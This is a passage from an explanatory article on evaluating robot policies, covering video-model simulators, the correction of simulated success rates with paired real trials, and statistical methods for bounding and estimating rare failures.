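NVIDIA's researchers object that preparing one scene this way can take over an hour, which is impractical for a benchmark with hundreds of scenes. This is less of a problem for a company that wants to test its robot in one particular warehouse. Photographs also don't show how heavy or slippery an object is, which is a more basic limitation. Better images should help with policies like Octo-Base that are sensitive to color, but they won't stop a simulated spoon from slipping out of the gripper.

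### Testing a policy inside generated video

A *video world model* is a neural network that generates the camera images a robot's actions would produce. It learns from video how objects tend to move, so nobody has to build a three-dimensional model of each object or look up its friction. This is attractive for cloth, liquids and people, which are difficult for physics simulators.

The Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, adapted the company's Veo 2 video generator by training it further on robot data. A trial with a two-armed robot works as follows:

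1. The policy receives an instruction and a starting image from each of the robot's four cameras.
2. It outputs the next second of movements.
3. The video model generates the images that all four cameras would record during those movements.
4. The policy receives the latest generated images, and the cycle repeats until the video is eight seconds long.
5. A person watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

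Researchers tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, using the same 80 combinations of scene and instruction in a video model and on real robots. The video model ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear relationship with the real ones. But the predicted rates were lower than the real rates.

To test harder conditions, the team used an image-editing model to add a colored cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to the starting image, then recreated the edited scenes with real props. For the best policy, the video model correctly predicted that extra toys would hurt performance the least, a new background more, and a new object to pick up the most. The correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86, with an MMRV of 0.06. The generated videos also showed that many failures happened because the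 robot went for a familiar object when asked for an unfamiliar one.

The study included more than 1,600 real trials, a large number for robotics, so its estimate of each policy's real success rate is fairly precise. But the evidence about ranking comes from eight versions of one model, all trained by the same team. These versions may react to errors in the generated images more similarly than policies from different developers would.

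According to the Gemini Robotics Team, WorldGym and Ctrl-World showed in 2025 that video models can indicate both relative and absolute performance on familiar tasks. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* also found that GPT-5's scores for generated videos agreed closely with the results of real trials. However, the DeepMind team's predictions were too low, which shows that a good ranking doesn't guarantee absolute accuracy.

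### Invented objects and contacts

A video model can make objects appear or disappear between images, whereas a physics simulator keeps them in the scene even if it gets their friction wrong. In one of DeepMind's generated videos, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling something else. DeepMind reports that contact is still difficult to generate, particularly with small objects.

These errors can change a trial's outcome in either direction. The video model may draw a grape moving with a gripper that closed just beside it, so that a failed grasp counts as a success, or it may make a properly held grape disappear, which counts as a drop. Each generated image also becomes part of the policy's next input, so a small mistake can lead the robot to do something it would never do in reality. This is more likely to happen in longer tasks. DeepMind's trials lasted eight seconds. Many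 household chores take more than a minute, and the team describes generating consistent videos of a minute or more as an unsolved problem.

Like scoring mistakes, these errors distort the measured failure rate most when the robot is reliable. If invented events reversed the outcome of 3% of generated trials, a robot that really fails 1% of the time would appear to fail about 4%.

Scoring adds a second source of error. People scored DeepMind's videos, which limits how many trials the team can run, and the team plans to use vision-language models instead. Those models could score a video incorrectly, for example if it is unclear whether the generated gripper is holding a grape.

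### Which uses the evidence supports

Simulation is most useful when a team is developing a policy and has many versions to compare. Running 50 real trials on each of 20 versions takes 1,000 trials, but only 250 if the team first uses a simulator to pick the best five. The simulator will sometimes discard the best version, as would have happened on three of AutoEval's tasks if only the simulator's top-ranked version had been kept, but the real trials still protect the team from choosing a bad one. Simulated trials are also easy to repeat from identical starting positions, without an operator having to match every scene to a photograph.

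Simulation is also well suited to looking for dangerous behavior, because no one can get hurt. DeepMind's team generated hazardous scenes and watched what the policy did. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still on the keyboard. The team then reproduced both mistakes on a real robot with props. As with a demonstration video, a single confirmed case shows that the problem exists, but not how often it would happen in a real home.

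The evidence that simulators can rank policies correctly is weaker than the published correlations suggest, because each correlation is calculated from so few policies. For a correlation of 0.92 across six policies, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.99. The policies in these studies also differ far more in success rate than those a buyer would typically choose between. A simulator that can tell a 30% success rate from an 80% one may not help a buyer choose between 95% and 98%.

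Researchers can also end up fitting the simulator to results they already have. SIMPLER tuned its simulated arm using recorded movements instead of success rates, which avoids the most obvious form of this problem. But it recommended matched images over randomized ones after seeing which agreed better with the real trials, so the published correlation for matched images is probably slightly too high. Its gift-paper test is more convincing because the prediction came before anyone wrapped the real arm. In a stronger test, researchers would freeze the simulator, wait for new policies from other developers, and publish the predicted results before anyone ran the real trials.

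A simulator that agrees with real tests for one set of policies may not agree for newer ones. SIMPLER's simulated results had an average correlation of 0.92 with real results for its original six policies, but it failed badly on two of AutoEval's four tasks and had an average rank correlation of only 0.40 in the 2026 comparison. These tests used different robots and tasks, so they don't prove that newer policies caused the decline. There are still good reasons to expect agreement to weaken as policies change. Developers who train on simulated data may produce policies that exploit a simulator's quirks. Also, as policies improve, they stop making the obvious mistakes that any simulator can reproduce, and their remaining mistakes depend more on details like friction and timing, which simulators get wrong.

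No study described here shows that a simulated failure rate can stand in for a real one. Running more simulated trials doesn't solve this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the success rate in the simulator. On the sink task, Open π0's simulated success rate was 82 percentage points below its real one, and more simulated trials would not have corrected that error. To measure a simulator's error, a team has to run some of the same trials on the real robot.

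## Correcting simulated results with real trials

*Prediction-powered inference* combines many simulated trials with a few real ones. The tester uses the real trials to measure the simulator's average error, then subtracts it from the simulated result. Astronomers can classify galaxies this way, with people labeling a few images and a neural network labeling the rest. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that, for averages, the method is the same as the older "difference estimator" from survey statistics.

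### Adding the error back

Suppose a robot succeeds in 82% of 1,000 simulated trials. The tester also runs 50 paired trials, in which the robot faces the same situation once in reality and once in simulation. The real robot succeeds in 35 of them (70%) and the simulated one in 40 (80%). The simulated rate was 10 percentage points too high in the paired trials, so the corrected success rate is 82 − 10, or 72%.

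If S is a simulated score and Y a real one, the formula is

estimate = average S in the bulk trials + average of (Y − S) in the paired trials

The corrected estimate is two points higher than the 70% from the real trials because the 50 paired situations were probably a little harder than usual. The simulator did slightly worse on them than on the 1,000 others.

The estimate is right on average, however bad the simulator is, because the two simulated averages cancel over many repeated tests and leave the real average. A bad simulator makes the estimate less precise, and can easily make it less precise than an estimate from the real trials alone.

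### When simulation saves real trials

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how much scores differ between trials. With N bulk simulated trials and n pairs, the variance of the corrected estimate is

Var(S)/N + Var(Y − S)/n

If simulation is so cheap that N is enormous, the first term disappears. The variance from n real trials alone is Var(Y)/n. Simulation therefore helps only if

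Var(Y − S) < Var(Y)

In words, the paired differences must vary less than the real outcomes do. Here are three ways the 50 pairs could have turned out, all with 35 real successes and 40 simulated ones:

| Only the simulated robot succeeds | Only the real robot succeeds | Correlation | Real trials needed for the same precision without simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pairs | 0 pairs | 0.76 | 117 |
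| 8 pairs | 3 pairs | 0.44 | 50 |
| 10 pairs | 5 pairs | 0.22 | 36 |

The estimate is 72% in every case. In the first row, simulation more than doubles the value of the 50 real trials. It makes no difference in the second row, and in the third the tester would have done better using the real trials alone.

The variance of the differences depends on ρ, the correlation between real and simulated scores:

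Var(Y − S) = Var(Y) + Var(S) − 2ρ√(Var(Y) × Var(S))

The variance of the difference between real scores Y and simulated scores S is smaller than Var(Y) only if their correlation ρ is greater than half of √(Var(S)/Var(Y)). When real and simulated scores have equal variance, the correlation has to exceed 0.5.

This correlation is measured across situations for a single policy, whereas most correlations used to judge simulators are measured across policies. A simulator that ranks policies perfectly may still be unable to predict which mugs a given policy will drop.

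The correction also doesn't help when the simulator is wrong about most trials. In AutoEval's sink task, Open π0 succeeded in 47 real trials and 6 simulated ones, so at least 41 of the 50 pairs would disagree, however the trials were matched. The differences would have a variance of at least 0.15, compared with 0.06 for the real outcomes.

### How SureSim works

Badithela and colleagues applied this method to robot arms in October 2025, in a system called SureSim:

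1. The tester draws many situations at random from the conditions of interest, such as combinations of an object and a starting position.
2. Software rebuilds each situation in a simulator and runs the policy there.
3. The tester picks a small random subset of the situations and runs the policy on the real robot in each.
4. The average difference between real and simulated scores in these pairs corrects the average simulated score.
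5. An algorithm computes a confidence interval for the real average.

Step 5 uses a betting game much like the one in N-SCORE. For each possible average score, such as 0.6, an imaginary player bets that the true average is different. If the player wins enough money, the algorithm rules that value out. The interval contains the remaining values. This works for any number of trials, as long as the scores have a known minimum and maximum.

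The team used a Franka Panda arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. For the bulk simulated trials, the team added up to about 2,100 objects from an existing library. It tested two policies and gave both progress scores. One had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and the team tested it on other objects. The other was π0, trained further to put seven kinds of object in a box.

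A policy's movements are partly random, so a single simulated trial is a poor prediction of a single real one. If a robot succeeded 90% of the time in every situation, its failures would be pure luck, and even a perfect simulator couldn't predict them. The differences between paired real and simulated outcomes would then have twice the variance of the real outcomes. To reduce this noise, the team averaged 20 simulated runs for each real starting position, with the simulated starting positions varied slightly.

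Each test used 60 pairs, and the team averaged the results over 100 random selections of them:

| Test | Average real score | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | 0.98 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

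For the tomato policy, each "trial" was an object tested from five positions, so the 60 pairs required 300 runs of the real robot.

In the last test, π0 almost always succeeded, and the simulator couldn't predict its few failures. The differences between the real and simulated scores varied twice as much as the real scores, so extra simulation didn't help.

With unlimited simulation, the variances in the first two rows would allow about 48% and 35% fewer real trials. The actual reductions were smaller, probably because an interval that is valid for small samples has to be wider. A 25% reduction means that 60 real trials give as precise an estimate as 80 would without simulation. Modeling 120 objects, scanning the room and aligning the cameras could easily take longer than running 20 more trials. The method makes more sense for a company that will test many versions of a policy in the same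 simulated scenes.

A later test had more dramatic results but weaker evidence. *Beyond Binary Success: A Diagnostic Meta-Evaluation Framework for Fine-Grained Manipulation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two policies on grasping an E-shaped object, using a real arm and simulation. The researchers ran 1,000 simulated trials and three sets of 20 real-simulated pairs for each policy, plus 300 real trials as a reference. For π0.5, the real trials in the three sets gave success rates of 75%, 55% and 75% on their own. The corrected rates were 70%, 66% and 71%, and the reference was 65%.

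The corrected rates are much closer together, but with only three sets per policy, the improvement may well have been luck. The real and simulated outcomes disagreed in 19 of the 60 pairs. The paired differences had a variance of 0.31, compared with 0.22 for the real outcomes, so the correction should have made the estimates slightly less stable. The same was true of the other policy, π0.

### Using only part of the correction

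A tester who doesn't fully trust a simulator can give it less weight. *Control variates* do this by multiplying every simulated score by a coefficient β:

estimate = β × average S in the bulk trials + average of (Y − βS) in the paired trials

Setting β to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulator. With abundant simulation, the best value is the covariance of Y and S divided by the variance of S. The variance of the estimate is then (1 − ρ²) × Var(Y)/n, so simulation saves a share ρ² of the real trials:

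| Correlation | Real trials saved with β = 1, if real and simulated scores vary equally | Real trials saved with the best β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | None (40% more needed) | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 40% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 81% |

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on self-driving cars and a four-legged robot. For the cars, they measured how close a car came to other vehicles at intersections, using 138 real drives, simulated reconstructions of those drives and 781 further simulated drives. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, and the combined estimate was as precise as one from 807 real drives alone. For the walking robot, they measured how accurately it followed speed commands. The correlation was only 0.07, and adding 400 simulated runs reduced the variance of the estimate by less than 1%. A learned correction that accounted for commanded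 speed raised the correlation to 0.62, but training it used up some of the real trials, and the variance fell by only about 6%.

The best β can never make an estimate worse in theory, but the tester has to estimate β from the same scarce real trials. Mani and colleagues calculate that, for normally distributed scores, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 real trials. Using the same trials to choose β and calculate the result can also make the confidence interval too narrow. Badithela and colleagues saw this problem in tests on artificial data, where intervals from control variates missed the true average too often as the amount of simulated data grew.

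A small pilot test won't reliably show whether the correlation is high enough. If 20 pairs have a correlation of 0.5, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.77. Choosing between two simulators by correlation is even harder, and Abuelsamen estimates that telling their correlations apart takes several hundred pairs.

### Doing without matched pairs

Matching a real scene exactly in simulation can be impractical because the tester may not know where each object is to the nearest centimeter. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) replaced the paired simulation with a neural network that predicts success from a photograph of the starting scene. For a block-stacking task, they trained the network first on 5,000 simulated trials of a different policy, then on 100 real trials of the policy they wanted to test. They also photographed 200 real arrangements of the blocks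 without running the robot.

The network's average prediction for the 200 photographs replaces the bulk simulated result. The real trials then give the network's average error, with each trial compared against the prediction of a version of the network trained without it. This consistently reduced the variance compared with using the 100 real trials alone. The largest reduction in the study, 38.4%, came from a driving test that used a detailed simulator in place of the real world.

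The method is attractive for household robots because photographs of real kitchens are much cheaper than trials in them. But it can only use clues that are visible before the robot moves, so it may miss a failure caused by a slippery glass.

### Video models and comparisons between policies

Video world models could also supply the simulated trials. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) presents a benchmark of paired real and generated trials, the kind of data the correction needs, and uses it to study seven video models with more than 324,000 generated trials.

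Video models can be heavily biased toward success. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), tasks were easier in two video models than on a real robot, though each policy had only five real trials per task. In *DreamTrue* (2026), existing video models often turned failed grasps into successes, and their success rates were off by an average of 13 percentage points. Further training reduced this error to 7 points. Both errors were measured against a physics simulator, so they could be different against a real robot.

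The correction removes an average error of 13 points as easily as one of 2 points. Generated trials that show success where the real robot would fail are a more lasting problem, because they also lower the correlation between generated and real results, which the correction doesn't restore.

Snyder and colleagues noted in March 2026 that existing methods for combining real and simulated trials didn't address comparing two policies. The obvious approach is to correct the simulated difference between the policies with the real difference. If the simulator's error is the same for both policies in a given situation, the errors cancel and the comparison requires few real trials.

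Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, found little of this benefit in two simulated walking and running tasks. They trained 45 policies per task and compared a learned model's predictions with results from the original simulator. The model ranked about 98% of policy pairs correctly on one task and 90% on the other. But the correlations between its errors for two policies starting from the same position were only 0.01 and 0.09, so matching the starting positions barely changed the precision. Different policies soon move into different situations, where the model makes different mistakes. The study included no physical robots, but the same problem could arise when two policies make a robot arm reach for a mug differently.

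AnyRank, the method for ranking several policies, uses simulated results as prior information and then runs real trials. When Badithela and colleagues tried a video model for this purpose, it identified one outlying policy but ranked the others poorly.

### What the guarantee requires

As with any confidence interval, the tester must sample the real situations from the conditions of interest. The bulk simulated trials must also represent the same conditions as the pairs. In the first example, the tester assumed that the simulated results were better in the bulk trials (82%) than in the pairs (80%) by chance. If the bulk trials had easier objects, the extra two points are an error, and running more simulated trials won't remove it.

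SureSim's experiments met this requirement only approximately, since the real objects and the library objects came from different collections. With four starting positions, π0 had an average simulated score of 0.82 on models of the real objects and 0.77 on the library objects. The correction therefore lowers its estimated real score from about 0.83 to 0.78. The lower estimate is more accurate if the real objects happened to be easy, but it is too low if the library objects are harder than those the robot will meet. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that no sufficiently large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists yet.

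Each simulated scene in a pair also has to match its real trial closely. If the tester puts the simulated mug in slightly the wrong place, the correlation falls and the interval widens, but the estimate stays unbiased as long as the bulk scenes have the same kind of error. The estimate can become biased if the tester takes more care over the paired scenes than the bulk scenes, or adjusts the paired scenes after seeing the real results, because the error measured on the pairs then no longer applies to the bulk trials.

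### When no real trial fails

Suppose all 50 real trials succeed, while the simulator records 47 successes in the pairs (94%) and a 95% success rate in bulk. The corrected success rate is 95 + (100 − 94) = 101%, which is impossible. With 48 simulated successes in the pairs, it would be 99%. The real outcomes don't vary, so all of the variation comes from the simulator.

In two or three of the pairs, the robot failed in simulation but succeeded in reality. The pairs can't show whether any failures in the bulk trials would happen in reality. Control variates don't solve this, because the estimated β is zero when every real score is the same. The tester is then left with the real trials alone.

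Even an unusually good simulator may not help much when the robot is reliable. Suppose a robot fails in 1% of situations, and the simulator predicts all of those failures but also predicts failure in another 1% of situations where the robot succeeds. The paired differences then have the same variance as the real outcomes, so the basic correction doesn't reduce the number of real trials needed. The best β would cut that number by about half, but estimating it requires pairs in which the real robot fails, which would occur only about once in 100 real trials.

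## Estimating rare failures

A robot that fails 2% of the time has about a 36% chance of succeeding in all 50 of its real trials, which would give it a measured failure rate of zero. A run without failures therefore shows only that the robot's true failure rate is probably below some limit.

### A run with no failures

If the failure rate is f and the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The tester can rule out any failure rate that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The 95% upper bound is therefore the value of f at which

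(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, or f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this is roughly 3/n for large n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. The exact bound is 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50. The same rule works for time, so a robot that runs for 1,000 hours without a failure probably averages fewer than three failures per 1,000 hours.

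Vincent and colleagues note that robotics researchers commonly test a policy with fewer than 50 trials. Even if every trial succeeds, such a test can't show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. The table gives the number of trials needed to show lower rates with the same confidence. The last column assumes a robot that makes 500 attempts in an eight-hour shift.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Shifts with no failures |
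|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 470 | less than 1 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,700 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,000 | 60 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | about 470,000 | 600 |

A tester who plans 299 trials and sees one failure can't start a new count, because a robot that fails 1% of the time will eventually produce 299 successes in a row, after about 1,900 trials on average. The tester has to count all the trials, or decide in advance how many failures to allow.

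To have a good chance of passing, a robot also has to be much more reliable than the test would show. Completing 299 trials without a failure would show only that its failure rate is below 1%, but to have an 80% chance of doing so, it needs a true failure rate of about 0.07%.

### How many failures an estimate needs

An upper bound on the failure rate may satisfy a buyer who only wants to know that a robot is reliable enough, but estimating the rate itself requires observing failures. If a tester sees x independent failures, the count typically varies by about √x from one test to the next, so the relative error in the estimated rate is about 1/√x. Four failures give an error of about 50%, 25 give 20%, and 100 give 10%.

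The number of trials doesn't appear in this formula, but it determines how long testing takes. A robot's failure rate gets harder to measure as the robot improves, because it takes more trials to collect the same number of failures. Collecting 100 failures takes about 10,000 trials if the robot fails 1% of the time and a million if it fails 0.01% of the time.

Comparing two versions of a robot also takes many trials when failures are rare. If an update cut the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, a tester would need about 47,000 trials of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

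### The classic limits on testing

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for American drivers. They imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour and calculated how far it would have to go:

| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported crashes |
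|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than for human drivers, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 1.6 million miles (1 month) |
| Estimate a rate equal to that of human drivers to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) |
| Detect a rate 20% lower than for human drivers, with 80% probability | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

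Testing the cars for crashes is slow but feasible, whereas testing them for deaths before selling them is infeasible. The same distinction applies to robots. A warehouse can measure within days how often a robot drops a parcel. Under the severity scale described earlier, a robot should kill someone no more than once in a million hours, and showing this would take three million hours without a death. A thousand robots working around the clock would need 125 days, and their software could not change during that time.

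Software engineers had reached similar conclusions decades earlier. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take over a million years, on average, to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

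Engineers can try to predict a system's reliability from how quickly it improves as they find and fix faults. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an earlier experiment. One program's probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first bug fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

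Improvement also tends to slow down, because the faults that cause the most failures usually appear first. In one command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

They also calculated what a clean run says about the future. If an observer starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate and sees no failures in t₀ hours, the probability of another t hours without a failure is

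t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. Establishing a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours requires either a million failure-free hours of testing or strong reasons, before testing starts, to believe that the system is that reliable.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

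### Starting from other evidence

Testers usually have some evidence about a robot's reliability before they test it. Its makers may have verified an emergency stop, run thousands of simulated trials or sold a similar model. A Bayesian tester can include this evidence in the prior, but if the test produces few or no failures, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the prior's shape. A tester who chooses that shape for convenience may add assumptions that the evidence doesn't support.

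In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the tester states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious target ε. Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to self-driving cars.

Suppose the tester wants to claim that the failure rate is below p, which is higher than ε. If there are no failures in n trials, the worst prior puts all the belief in a good robot at exactly ε and all the doubt just above p, where a bad robot is hardest to detect. The confidence after the test is then

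θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For a claim that a robot fails less than 0.1% of the time, with a target of 0.01%, the formula gives these requirements for 95% confidence:

| Confidence before testing that the target is met | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 70% | 2,330 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

With no prior evidence, the ordinary bound requires 2,995 trials without a failure. A tester who is 90% confident before testing needs fewer than a third as many. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that high prior confidence could make the required testing feasible for self-driving cars.

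The obvious objection is that the result depends mostly on the prior. In the last row, the tester makes the claim without running the robot. Researchers who use the method accept that the prior matters this much. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing list post by one of the people who revisited the RAND calculation, says that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

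A company's past products may be weaker evidence of a new product's reliability than the company expects. Littlewood and Strigini show that if n earlier products all met their target and nothing else is known, the next one has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting its target. Four successful robots would therefore justify 83% confidence in the fifth, which reduces the requirement in the example to about 1,480 clean trials. But this assumes that the fifth robot resembles the others, and that each of them is already known to fail no more than 0.01% of the time. Showing that by testing would have taken about 30,000 clean trials per robot.

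Evidence about a simple safety device is easier to defend. Zhao and colleagues suggest building prior confidence on subsystems that don't rely on machine learning, because engineers can verify them by conventional methods. On a robot arm, one such subsystem could be a limit on motor force. Evidence that the limit works may support a claim about how often the arm crushes fingers, but not about how often it breaks glasses.

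Conservative inference can also be extremely pessimistic once a failure occurs. Suppose the tester with 90% prior confidence sees one failure in the 830 trials. If a good robot fails exactly 0.01% of the time, confidence in the claim falls from 95% to 65%. But the tester has assumed only that a good robot's failure rate is at most 0.01%. If that rate could be as low as one in a million, then under the worst-case prior a good robot would almost never have produced the failure, and confidence falls to 2%. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the tester can rule out unrealistically low failure rates.

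Poor records can instead make a system look safer than it is. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) found that logs that record failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. For a car's safety monitor, the type distinguishes braking for no reason from failing to brake for a hazard. A robot's log should likewise distinguish dropping a sock from colliding with a person.

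### Testing a hazard more often than it occurs

Testers can also observe rare failures more often by concentrating on the conditions that cause them. *Importance sampling*, the weighting used earlier to correct a test with too many difficult conditions, keeps this from distorting the estimated failure rate.

Suppose a hazard, such as a wet glass, occurs in 1% of a robot's work and makes it fail 20% of the time. In the other 99% of its work, the robot fails 0.01% of the time. Its overall failure rate is

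0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.01% = about 0.21%

A thousand ordinary trials would contain about two failures, too few for a useful estimate. The tester instead spends 500 trials on wet glasses and 500 on everything else. The weights are the shares of use divided by the shares of the test:

| Condition | Share of use | Share of test | Weight | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet glass | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 100 |
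| Everything else | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0.05 |

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failures' weights divided by the number of trials. On average this is (100 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1.98) / 1,000, which is again about 0.21%. The typical error is about a third of that from 1,000 ordinary trials, so the tester would need about 9,000 ordinary trials to match it.

Most of the remaining error comes from the half of the test where failures almost never happen. In about 95% of such tests, the robot has no failures outside the hazard, and the estimate is close to 0.20%. In most of the other tests, it has one such failure, whose weight of 1.98 roughly doubles the estimate to 0.40%.

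Studying one hazard closely doesn't show that the rest of the robot's work is safe, and the half of the test without failures is too small to show it either. By the rule of three, 500 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.6%. Unless the tester has other evidence that ordinary failures are as rare as 0.01%, the robot's overall failure rate could be about 0.8%, four times the estimate.

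Weights can become much larger than 1.98. If a tester rarely samples a condition that is common in use, a single failure under that condition can dominate the result. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) limit the weights by always drawing some tests from ordinary use. No weight can exceed 2 if half of the tests are drawn this way, or 10 if a tenth are.

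They also point out that the usual bounds for counts of successes and failures don't apply to weighted results, and derive one that does. For N tests with an average weighted score Z̄, a sample variance V and a maximum weight W, their 95% upper bound is

Z̄ + √(2V ln 40 / N) + 7W ln 40 / (3(N − 1))

In a simple simulation of one car braking behind another, this bound approached the true failure rate faster than an ordinary bound. With ten times as many tests, its gap from the true rate shrank to about a tenth of its original size, compared with about a third for the ordinary bound.

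A small weighted test can still give a poor guarantee. For the 1,000 tests in the wet-glass example, the formula gives an upper bound of about 2%, nearly ten times the estimate. Two failures in 1,000 ordinary trials would give an upper bound of about 0.6%. The weighted bound is higher because the formula's last term allows for heavily weighted failures that the test happened to miss. That term shrinks quickly with more tests, so the bound is better suited to simulators, which can run many more tests than physical robots can.

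### A walking robot and a banana

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling to estimate how often a policy for the Go2, a four-legged robot, fails in a physics simulator. The robot had to walk over bumps and dips without falling, getting stuck, hitting its body or thighs too hard, or running out of time. It failed in an estimated 3.58 of every 10,000 runs.

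At a rate of about one failure in 2,800 runs, ordinary testing would take about 280,000 runs to produce 100 failures. He and colleagues instead trained a small neural network to predict which terrain would make the robot fail. During each run, software scored 10,000 possible bumps and dips of varying position, width and height, and favored those with high scores. Each step received a weight, and the product of these weights was the weight of the run.

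The method found at least 681 failures of the original policy in about 120,000 runs, about 16 times as many as the roughly 43 expected from ordinary sampling. An improved version of the policy had an estimated failure rate of 1.47 in 10,000.

The gain in precision is probably smaller than the gain in the number of failures. If all 681 failures had equal weights, the relative error would be about 4%. But if 680 of them had a weight of 0.05 and one had a weight of 10, that one would account for more than a fifth of the estimate. Multiplying weights over many steps makes this imbalance more likely. When He and colleagues favored risky terrain, they still drew 1% of the terrain uniformly, which limits the weight of one step to 100. Two steps at that limit in the same run would give a weight of 10,000. They therefore warn that testers must judge the precision from the weights and outcomes they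 observe. A convincing check would be to compare the weighted estimate with one from several hundred thousand ordinary runs in the same simulator.

They also tried weighted testing on a real robot arm, which used π0.5 to put a banana on a plate. Software chose the starting positions of the banana and plate, favoring those that another small network rated as risky. Each policy had 50 trials:

| Policy | Estimated failure rate | 95% interval |
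|---|---|---|
| π0.5 before the improvement | 11.15% | 6.22% to 16.72% |
| Improved system | 3.72% | 1.31% to 6.63% |

The first interval is narrower than the range of about 6% to 24% that six failures in 50 ordinary trials would give, but the weighted estimate may be less precise than this suggests. The *effective sample size*, (ΣW)² / ΣW², measures how evenly the weights are spread, and equals the number of trials when all the weights are the same. Here it was only 12.44, so a few trials had much of the total weight.

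He and colleagues calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the 50 recorded trials, so the intervals can't reflect heavily weighted failures that could have occurred but didn't. When they collected training demonstrations for this task, they drew 10% of the positions uniformly, which allows weights of up to 10. If they used the same rule for the test, one failure with the maximum weight would have raised the estimate by 20 percentage points.

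The experiment shows that weighted testing is practical on a physical arm, at least for a task whose risks depend on where two objects are. It doesn't show that the method can measure a rare failure on such an arm, because a failure rate of 4% or 11% is high enough to measure with a few hundred ordinary trials.

### Splitting a failure into stages

Importance sampling requires the tester to know roughly where the failures are. *Splitting* methods need only a way to tell that a failure is getting closer. Suppose a simulated robot carries a glass that falls once in 10,000 runs, and that the glass always tilts further and further before it falls:

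1. The tester runs the simulator 1,000 times. In about 100 runs, the glass tilts by at least 5 degrees, and the software saves the exact state of the simulation at that moment.
2. The software starts 1,000 new runs from the saved states, with new random disturbances. In about 100 of them, the tilt reaches 10 degrees.
3. It repeats the process from 10 degrees to 15, and then from 15 degrees to a fall.
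4. The tester multiplies the shares of runs that reached each stage: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

This takes 4,000 runs, most of them partial. If the restarted runs were independent, the relative error would be about 19%, and ordinary testing would need about 280,000 runs to match that. The actual reduction in runs is smaller because many restarted runs share the same history.

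Splitting is difficult on a physical robot because nobody can put a half-tilted glass back in exactly the same state a thousand times. Splitting also works only when the failure has warning signs. If a policy mistakes a glass for a steel cup and crushes it, the tilt of the glass gives no warning.

### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

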